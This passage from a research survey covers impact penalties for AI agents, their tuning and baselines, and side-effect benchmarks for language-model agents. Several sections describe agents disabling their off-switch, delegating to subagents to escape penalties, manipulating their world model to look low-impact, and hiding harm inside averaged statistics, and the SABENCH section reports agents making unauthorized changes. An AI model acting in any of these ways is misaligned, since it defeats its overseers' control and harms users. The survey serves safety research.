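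These are good results for a method with no information about green cells, but nobody yet knows why it works. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than using one, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds. The scaled version also compares the action with a no-op only one step ahead, as did the agent that failed Correction. The SafeLife tasks had no off-switch, so they could not test whether the scaled version would fail in the same way.

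### Size and harm

Lindner and colleagues object that such penalties measure the size of an impact, while R^env also depends on whether the impact is bad, neutral or good. They imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and gets a reward proportional to production. The penalty is the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with an idle plant.

Suppose two reactions each earn a reward of 10, but one releases 2 kg of toxic waste and the other 5 kg of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per kilogram released, the toxic reaction is worth 10 − 2λ, the oxygen reaction 10 − 5λ, and a shutdown 0. The agent picks the toxic reaction for every positive λ below 5 and shuts the plant down above 5, so no positive λ makes it choose the oxygen reaction.

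Weighting the waste by harm solves this. If a kilogram of toxic waste counts as 1 and a kilogram of oxygen as 0, the agent picks oxygen at any positive λ. But the example plant has many unknown reactions, and the designer would need a weight for every product of every reaction, which brings back the problem of listing everything that could go wrong.

The example is a bigger problem for a penalty based on mass than for RR or AUP. If toxic waste permanently kills the fish in a river, the agent can no longer reach any state with living fish, so RR rises. Oxygen that disperses adds little to the penalty. RR can capture this difference only if the agent's description of the world includes the fish, and even then, RR with equal weights doesn't reflect what people value. If one of the two vases in the earlier example were a paper cup, tearing it would still score 0.5.

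Naiff and Goel repeat an argument by Stuart Armstrong about measures that ignore human values. In his example, an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the measure is displaced mass, killing everyone would be a trivial change compared with that shift.

Naiff and Goel accept that a measure of impact must draw on human values, but expect this to be easier than learning those values in full. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland has a large impact but disagree about whether it is good. A designer can also err on the safe side by counting a change as large if anyone thinks it is. This is a fair reply to the chemical plant example. Most people would agree that 2 kg of poison matters more than 5 kg of oxygen, so the plant needs a measure of impact based on human judgement,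 but not a complete account of what is good.

### Changes for the better

Lindner and colleagues also want agents to produce good side effects that nobody planned. If the plant's AI found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, it should use that method, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. They concede that very good unplanned effects may be unlikely. Missing one is also easier to fix than poisoning a river, because a designer who learns of the method can add it to the reward.

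Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans say that AUP can distinguish positive from negative impact, because a designer can express what matters by choosing the value functions. But their formula for AUP takes the absolute value of each change, which removes the sign. Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 10 by default, polluting the river lowers it to 8, and cleaning the river raises it to 12. Both actions change the value by 2, so they receive the same penalty.

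The designer can make the measure distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones through the choice of goal, for example by giving full reward whenever the river is at least as clean as it is today. Polluting the river then lowers the attainable reward, while cleaning it leaves that reward unchanged. But someone has to write such a goal for everything that could get better or worse, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying these values is an open problem.

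Penalizing only losses would also remove the penalty for cleaning the river, without requiring special goals, but it would remove the penalty for disabling the off-switch too. The formula doesn't distinguish between these gains because it includes only the agent's own abilities, which increase both when the river valley is cleaner and when the agent has escaped shutdown.

### The jump and the landing

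In Turner and colleagues' rollouts, the agent takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent under this rule could jump but not plan its landing. The rollout would end in a fall, and the penalty would include damage that the agent would have avoided. They propose rollouts that follow a different policy, such as the agent's actual policy.

This would also help with the open door, at least if the penalty covers only losses. If the agent plans to close the door behind it, the vase survives in the rollout, so opening the door incurs no penalty. An agent that plans to leave the door open receives a penalty of 1 when it opens it. If the penalty also covers gains, closing the door still incurs a penalty of 1, and planning to close it no longer has an advantage.

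The remedy has drawbacks. The penalty now depends on the policy it is supposed to shape, so it shifts while the agent is learning. A rollout in which the agent stops is also useful because it reveals plans that are safe only if nobody interrupts them. For example, an agent that is switched off in mid-jump falls. Offsetting also returns within the period of the plan, as it does with Naiff and Goel's planning windows.

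### Helpers and world models

The 2021 paper does not cover two further difficulties. The first is an argument by Armstrong, summarized by Naiff and Goel. RR and AUP measure what one particular agent can do, so if that agent builds a subagent and gives up control of it, the measures do not count the subagent's abilities.

Suppose the auxiliary goal is to press a button ten steps away, and γ is 0.9. The goal's value is then 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If the agent walks up to the button, the value rises to 0.9 and the agent is penalized for the increase. If it instead builds a robot that walks past the button on a fixed route and takes no orders, the agent is still ten steps away and receives no penalty. If the agent could give the robot orders, it could have the robot press the button, and it would be penalized for the increase in value.

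The trick defeats penalties on gains in ability, the kind that make an agent accept shutdown. It does not directly defeat penalties on losses, because an agent that cripples itself while building a robot still loses abilities. But Naiff and Goel point out that a very powerful agent could change a great deal while keeping all its options, so a penalty on losses would restrain it little. A measure based on features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, avoids the subagent problem because it counts changes no matter who caused them, but designers must then decide which features to include.

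The second difficulty is that an agent outside a gridworld has to calculate the baseline and the deviation from its own model of the world, so errors in the model can make the penalty wrong. The agent also has an incentive to alter the model so that its plans appear to have little impact. And as the model improves, its concept of a small impact may diverge from the human one. Naiff and Goel found little research on either problem for impact penalties. The successful agents in Turner and colleagues' five gridworlds planned with perfect models, so those tests cannot show how serious the difficulty is.

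### Counting other people's interests

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, observe that RR, AUP and the future-task bonus all depend on what the agent itself will be able to do. They add the prospects of others to the reward instead. When the agent finishes in state s_T, it receives

α · Σ_V P(V) · V(s_T)

on top of its own reward (leaving out a discount). Each V is a guess at how well someone else could do from that state, P(V) is the probability of the guess, and α is how much the agent cares. A version closer to an impact penalty replaces V(s_T) with the smaller of V(s_T) and V(s_0), so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains none for helping them.

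In one gridworld experiment, two agents worked at the same time and needed the same key to make a box. With α at 0, the first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second could not finish and scored −123. Once α passed about 0.011, the first agent spent one more step returning the key, which lowered its score to −25 and raised the second agent's to −33. With α above 1, the first agent let the other use the key first, and their scores swapped.

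This approach separates two kinds of gain that AUP confuses. A cleaner river improves the prospects of the people who live beside it, while an agent that disables its off-switch improves mainly its own. But the agent can now trade one person's interests against another's. In one example, an agent that cared a lot about a neighbour's garden built a fence around it at a cost of 50, and the fence forced a third agent to take a longer route. Even the version that counts only losses may allow some harm if the agent does enough good to make up for it.

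Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open where a realistic set of guesses about other people's prospects would come from, and how to compare rewards that different people measure on different scales. For the chemical plant, a designer would have to say who lives downstream and what they need from the river. That list is shorter than a list of every waste product of every reaction, but it is still a large part of R^env.

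## Setting the strength of the penalty and testing the result

Researchers have interpreted the regularization strength λ in several ways. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as the designer's belief about how wrong the specified reward might be. A designer who suspects that the reward leaves a lot out would therefore set λ higher than one who trusts it.

λ converts units of impact into units of reward, much as a fee in euros per kilogram converts an amount of waste into money. Turner and colleagues showed that if a designer multiplies the reward by a positive number, multiplying λ by the same number leaves the agent's best policy unchanged. A designer who sets λ to 0.67 with a reward of 1 for finishing is therefore as cautious as one who sets λ to 33.5 with a reward of 50.

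Lindner and colleagues interpret λ in two more ways. The first comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is a belief held before seeing the evidence. The penalty resembles a prior in favour of leaving the world alone, and λ controls how far the specified reward can move the agent away from that prior. The second comes from optimization, where λ is the multiplier of an implied constraint. A designer might want the most reward possible with a total impact of at most C. If some λ makes a penalized agent choose the same plan as an agent under that limit, the designer can use λ to communicate the limit.

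In AUP, λ has a natural upper limit of 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode in most of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, and after that the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. All the auxiliary values fall to zero, so the penalty equals the scale it is divided by, which gives a ratio of 1. The reward for reaching the goal is then 1 − λ. At their default λ of 0.67, the agent still gains 0.33 by finishing. If λ is above 1, the reward is negative, so the agent never finishes.

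### Lowering λ until the agent is useful

The obvious way to find λ is to start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its job. Turner and colleagues thought this was possible in their gridworlds, and that it would reduce the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. In the gridworld with the crate, the agent caused side effects only when λ was small.

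Krakovna and colleagues used a similar rule in 2020 to set the weight of their future-task bonus. They tried eight values from 0.3 to 1000, roughly tripling each time, and kept the highest at which the agent still earned the full task reward. For agents that used a neural network, they required only 90% of the reward. Designers can follow this rule outside a gridworld because it requires only the task score, not a hidden record of side effects.

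Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the range of penalty strengths between a useless agent and a dangerous one may be very narrow. A designer might take a million steps through values at which the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range on the next step. Lindner and colleagues repeat the warning and add that other common tuning methods have the same problem.

Suppose an agent can do nothing, follow a careful plan with a reward of 0.34 and an impact of 1, or follow a reckless plan with a reward of 0.65 and an impact of 2. The careful plan is best only if λ is between 0.31 and 0.34. A designer who lowers λ in steps of 0.1 goes straight from inaction at 0.4 to harm at 0.3:

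| λ | Do nothing | Careful plan | Reckless plan | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.15 | nothing |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | careful |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | reckless |

In a simulator this does little damage, because the designer sees the reckless plan at 0.3, goes back and tries smaller steps. The warning matters more when the trial takes place in the real world, or when nobody recognizes the harm. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't, so people may believe λ is still in the safe range when it no longer is.

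Smaller steps don't help if there is no safe range. If the reckless plan earns 0.70 instead of 0.65, the agent prefers the careful plan to the reckless one only when λ is above 0.36, and to doing nothing only when λ is below 0.34. There is no safe range whenever the reckless plan earns more reward per unit of measured impact than the careful plan, as the toxic reaction did in the chemical plant.

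With a limit of 1 on the impact of every run, the agent would still choose the careful plan. If the limit applied only to the average impact, the agent would get more reward by tossing a coin between doing nothing and the reckless plan. The coin toss has an average impact of 1 and an average reward of 0.35.

Turner and colleagues' results include a case where no λ worked. The version of AUP without rollouts left its off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values it never reached the goal in any gridworld where reaching it ended the episode. With rollouts, a λ of 0.67 was enough. The width of the safe range therefore depends on the rest of the penalty, and if no λ works, the problem may be the baseline or the deviation measure.

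Armstrong and Levinstein expected that in many cases a powerful AI would have no safe range, because the mere news that it had done something might affect economic policy or the future of AI research. They suggested exempting the wanted effects from the penalty, since designers can describe those better than the effects they fear. If the AI's job is to send a message, the penalty would compare two worlds in which the same message goes out, one where the AI wrote it and one where a random generator happened to produce it. The AI then gains nothing by influencing the world in other ways, but the penalty no longer restrains what it writes.

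### When every action changes the weather

In a chaotic environment, tiny differences grow into large ones. If an agent crosses a street, it moves some air, and weeks later the weather is different from what it would have been. The inaction and stepwise baselines both compare the agent's world with one in which the air did not move, so almost any action seems to have a large impact.

Suppose a delivery earns 5 and the changed weather adds 10 to the measured deviation. A shortcut through a flower bed earns 0.6 more and adds another 1 to the deviation. The agent prefers the careful route to doing nothing only if λ is below 0.5, and prefers it to the shortcut only if λ is above 0.6, so no value of λ makes it deliver the parcel carefully. Without the effect on the weather, any λ above 0.6 would protect the flowers and still get the parcel delivered. Lindner and colleagues call this pressure toward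 doing nothing an inaction incentive. If the designer overcomes it by lowering λ below 0.5, the agent delivers the parcel but takes the shortcut through the flower bed.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans distinguish typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for many tasks, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon it carries. If only atypical actions have chaotic effects, a heavy penalty on them barely hinders normal work. Problems arise when the environment is sensitive to typical actions.

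The incentive gets stronger as the agent gets better at prediction. An agent with an excellent physics engine can trace how crossing the street will change next month's weather, while one with a crude model doesn't know about the change and so calculates no penalty for it. Making the agent worse at prediction wouldn't solve this, because it must also foresee the harm it is supposed to avoid.

A designer can instead describe the world more coarsely. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest grouping possible worlds into cells and treating all worlds in a cell as the same. For example, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop could track total sales instead of each customer. A coarse description leaves out differences in the positions of air molecules, but a storm still shows up in it. Lindner and colleagues also expect that advanced systems may benefit from changing their own description of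 the world to predict better, and the designer would then no longer control how coarse it is.

### Comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice, who wins. Any description of the world that includes the winner will show this effect. They still count the breakfast as low impact, because any number of small things could have swung such an election. They care about which changes someone could have predicted.

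Lindner and colleagues use this to propose a new kind of baseline. Let p(s_t|A) be the probability of state s_t given the agent's actions A, and p(s_t|B) its probability given the actions the baseline prescribes. Both probabilities average over every disturbance from outside the agent, and the penalty measures how far apart they are.

Suppose the probability of a storm on a certain day is 30% whether the agent stays at home or goes out. If the two weather histories are effectively independent by then, comparing one history from each case will find a storm in exactly one of them 42% of the time. But the difference between the probabilities is zero, so the agent receives no penalty for going out. If the agent does something that raises the probability of a storm to 80%, the difference is 0.5, and the penalty applies.

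Armstrong and Levinstein rejected the most common distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, because it can become infinite when something, such as the AI being switched on, is possible in one case and impossible in the other. They suggested using either the largest difference in the probability of any cell or a bounded divergence.

The proposal also depends on how uncertain the agent remains. An agent that could work out which breakfast leads to Alice's election would assign her victory a probability near 1 with apricots and near 0 with biscuits, and the large penalty would return. The designer would then have to average over disturbances that the agent can predict.

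Krakovna and colleagues want the opposite kind of comparison. An appendix to their 2020 paper describes a visitor who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases and should not break the vase in the other 90%. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the agent's effects with what this particular visitor was going to do.

An average can hide the behaviour that worries Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans. Suppose a visitor would knock over the vase in 10% of runs. The agent always prevents this, but breaks the vase itself in one ninth of the other runs to save time. The vase still breaks in 10% of runs, so the difference between the probabilities is zero. Comparing each run with its own baseline shows a deviation in 20% of runs, half of them interference and half damage.

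In a simulator, a designer can make this comparison by running the baseline with the same random numbers. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to make it outside a simulator. The comparison would also bring back the problem with the weather, since in a chaotic world a slightly different action produces a different storm even with the same random numbers.

A compromise would be to fix some random events and average over the rest. For example, the designer could compute the probabilities separately for clumsy and careful visitors while still averaging over the weather. This would reveal the agent's trick, since the vase's chance of breaking falls from 100% to zero with a clumsy visitor and rises from zero to 11% with a careful one. But the designer must decide which events to fix, and that requires knowing in advance where the agent might hide harm.

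### Staying close to a policy that works

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had put the comparison of probabilities into practice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, came close while working on reward hacking. Their penalty compares how often the agent visits each combination of state and action with how often a base policy does. The objective is

J(π, R_spec) − λ · √χ²(μ_π, μ_base)

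J is the average discounted reward of policy π, and μ_π and μ_base are the frequencies with which π and the base policy visit each situation. The χ² divergence is the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 over the situations the agent visits, so it rises steeply when the agent spends time in situations that are rare under the base policy.

They also derive a value for λ:

λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the specified reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the specified and true rewards under that policy. The formula gives a precise sense in which λ measures distrust of the specified reward. λ is 0.8σ when r is 0.6, and zero when the correlation is perfect.

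The theory also gives a minimum for how much the true reward improves over the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the specified reward rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 of its own standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the minimum is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. However, a designer can't calculate r without knowing something about the true reward. In the experiments, the researchers tried a range of penalty strengths.

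In one experiment, the agent gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its specified reward put the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health. The base policy had a true score of −72.6 (in thousands), and an agent without a penalty scored −599. Training chatbots on human ratings usually involves a KL penalty, which penalizes differences between the new model's choices and the old one's. The insulin agent scored −73.4 with that kind of penalty, because slightly smaller doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. It scored −47.6 with the χ² penalty on states and actions, close to the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true reward. These figures are medians over five runs at the best strength for each method, so they show how well the penalty can work when λ is well chosen.

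This method compares probabilities, as Lindner and colleagues proposed, but its baseline is a policy that already performs the task. Inaction would not work as the baseline because an agent that does nothing never reaches the goal. μ_base would then be zero at the goal, and χ² would be infinite for any agent that finished its task. The method therefore suits designers who want to improve on an existing system. It also uses overall frequencies, so it could miss the agent that replaces the visitor's accidents with its own.

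### Testing and asking

Lindner and colleagues recommend that designers revise all three choices together while testing the agent in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the one where it will work. For example, the designer of an AI that trades financial assets would first run it on historical data, then give it extreme inputs to see how it behaves outside familiar conditions. They also hope that research on interpreting and formally verifying machine-learning models will help designers predict what a system will do in new situations.

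Schimpf and Fluri ask for more in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, a forum post from an AI Safety Camp project. Their first requirement is a guarantee that the method works before the agent's first contact with the real world. Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task bonus all have to learn values by exploring. If the agent explores in a simulator, what it learns may not carry over, and if it explores in the real world, the penalty isn't ready when the agent first needs it. A series of increasingly realistic tests reduces the gap between the simulator and the real world, but even the last test still differs from the real world.

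Their second requirement is that the method work in chaotic environments that the agent only partly observes. All three methods assume that the agent sees the whole state, although Schimpf and Fluri think AUP could work without this if the agent can learn the auxiliary values. They expect errors in rollouts to build up over time, especially for the future-task bonus, which simulates the baseline from the beginning.

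The third requirement is that the method must not block every large impact, since some may be necessary. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans give the extreme example of an AI that has to prevent the development of a dangerous rival. If the rival destroys the world in the simulated baseline, no future task is achievable there, so the future-task bonus is zero whatever the agent does. The agent then pursues its specified reward without restraint, even if it has stopped the rival in reality.

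Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments, but their criticisms follow from how the methods work. Requiring a safety guarantee before deployment is reasonable for a system that could do irreversible damage as soon as it starts acting, but too strict for a software agent whose actions people can limit and reverse. For such agents, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* shows that a designer can adjust λ in response to violations and bound their long-run rate, provided that someone observes the violations and the default action is safe.

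Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the agent ask the designer for feedback when the penalty is high. This would help both when a task requires a large impact and when only a narrow range of λ works. In the example with the careful and reckless plans, an agent that asks about any plan with an impact of 1 or more would ask about both, and a person could approve the careful one. If the designer sets the threshold too low, the agent will ask some unnecessary questions.

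In a chaotic environment, though, the agent would ask about everything. Human approval also depends on people understanding the consequences of both the proposed action and doing nothing, as one reply to Schimpf and Fluri's post notes.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Agents built on language models now handle email, calendars and customer requests, where a side effect may be a message to the wrong person. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABENCH, a set of 201 such tasks. The researchers listed the changes the user had authorized for each task. A program then replays the agent's actions and checks separately whether the agent did the task and whether it made any unauthorized changes.

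The researchers ran 11 models once on every task. The models met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2%. The tasks contained four kinds of trap:

| Trap | Example of an unauthorized change | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forwarding one of two emails that fit the request, without asking which | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Answering a customer and also commenting on an internal ticket | 11.0% |
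| Wrong target | Replying to an older or similar email | 7.8% |
| Cascade | Moving a meeting and also sending unrequested invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. That figure includes the ambiguous tasks, which count as successes because they have no goal to fail. On the other tasks, the share was 4.1%, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 6.4%.

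Models that did about equally well on the tasks differed widely in their rates of unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but their rates of unauthorized changes were 7.5% and 23.9%. Newer models have since replaced several of the 11 tested, so the ranking will become outdated sooner than the finding that side effects can't be judged from a task score.

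SABENCH is a test rather than a penalty, but it depends on similar choices. Its baseline is the list of authorized changes, and its deviation measure is the number of changes outside that list. Every such change counts equally, whatever its severity, so a stray comment on a ticket adds as much as a confidential email sent to a stranger. Deciding what to authorize also takes judgement. Three people who had not worked on the paper reviewed a sample of changes, and the majority agreed with the program's result in 72 of the 78 cases where there was a clear majority.

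The researchers also tested a version of the advice to ask by instructing three models, on 115 of the tasks, to seek confirmation before making changes. Unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of runs that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Having the models write a structured preview of each change lowered task success less, but it clearly reduced unauthorized changes for only one of the three. The researchers also track how often a model asks unnecessarily, because an agent that always asked could avoid every violation and finish nothing, much like an agent with λ set too high.
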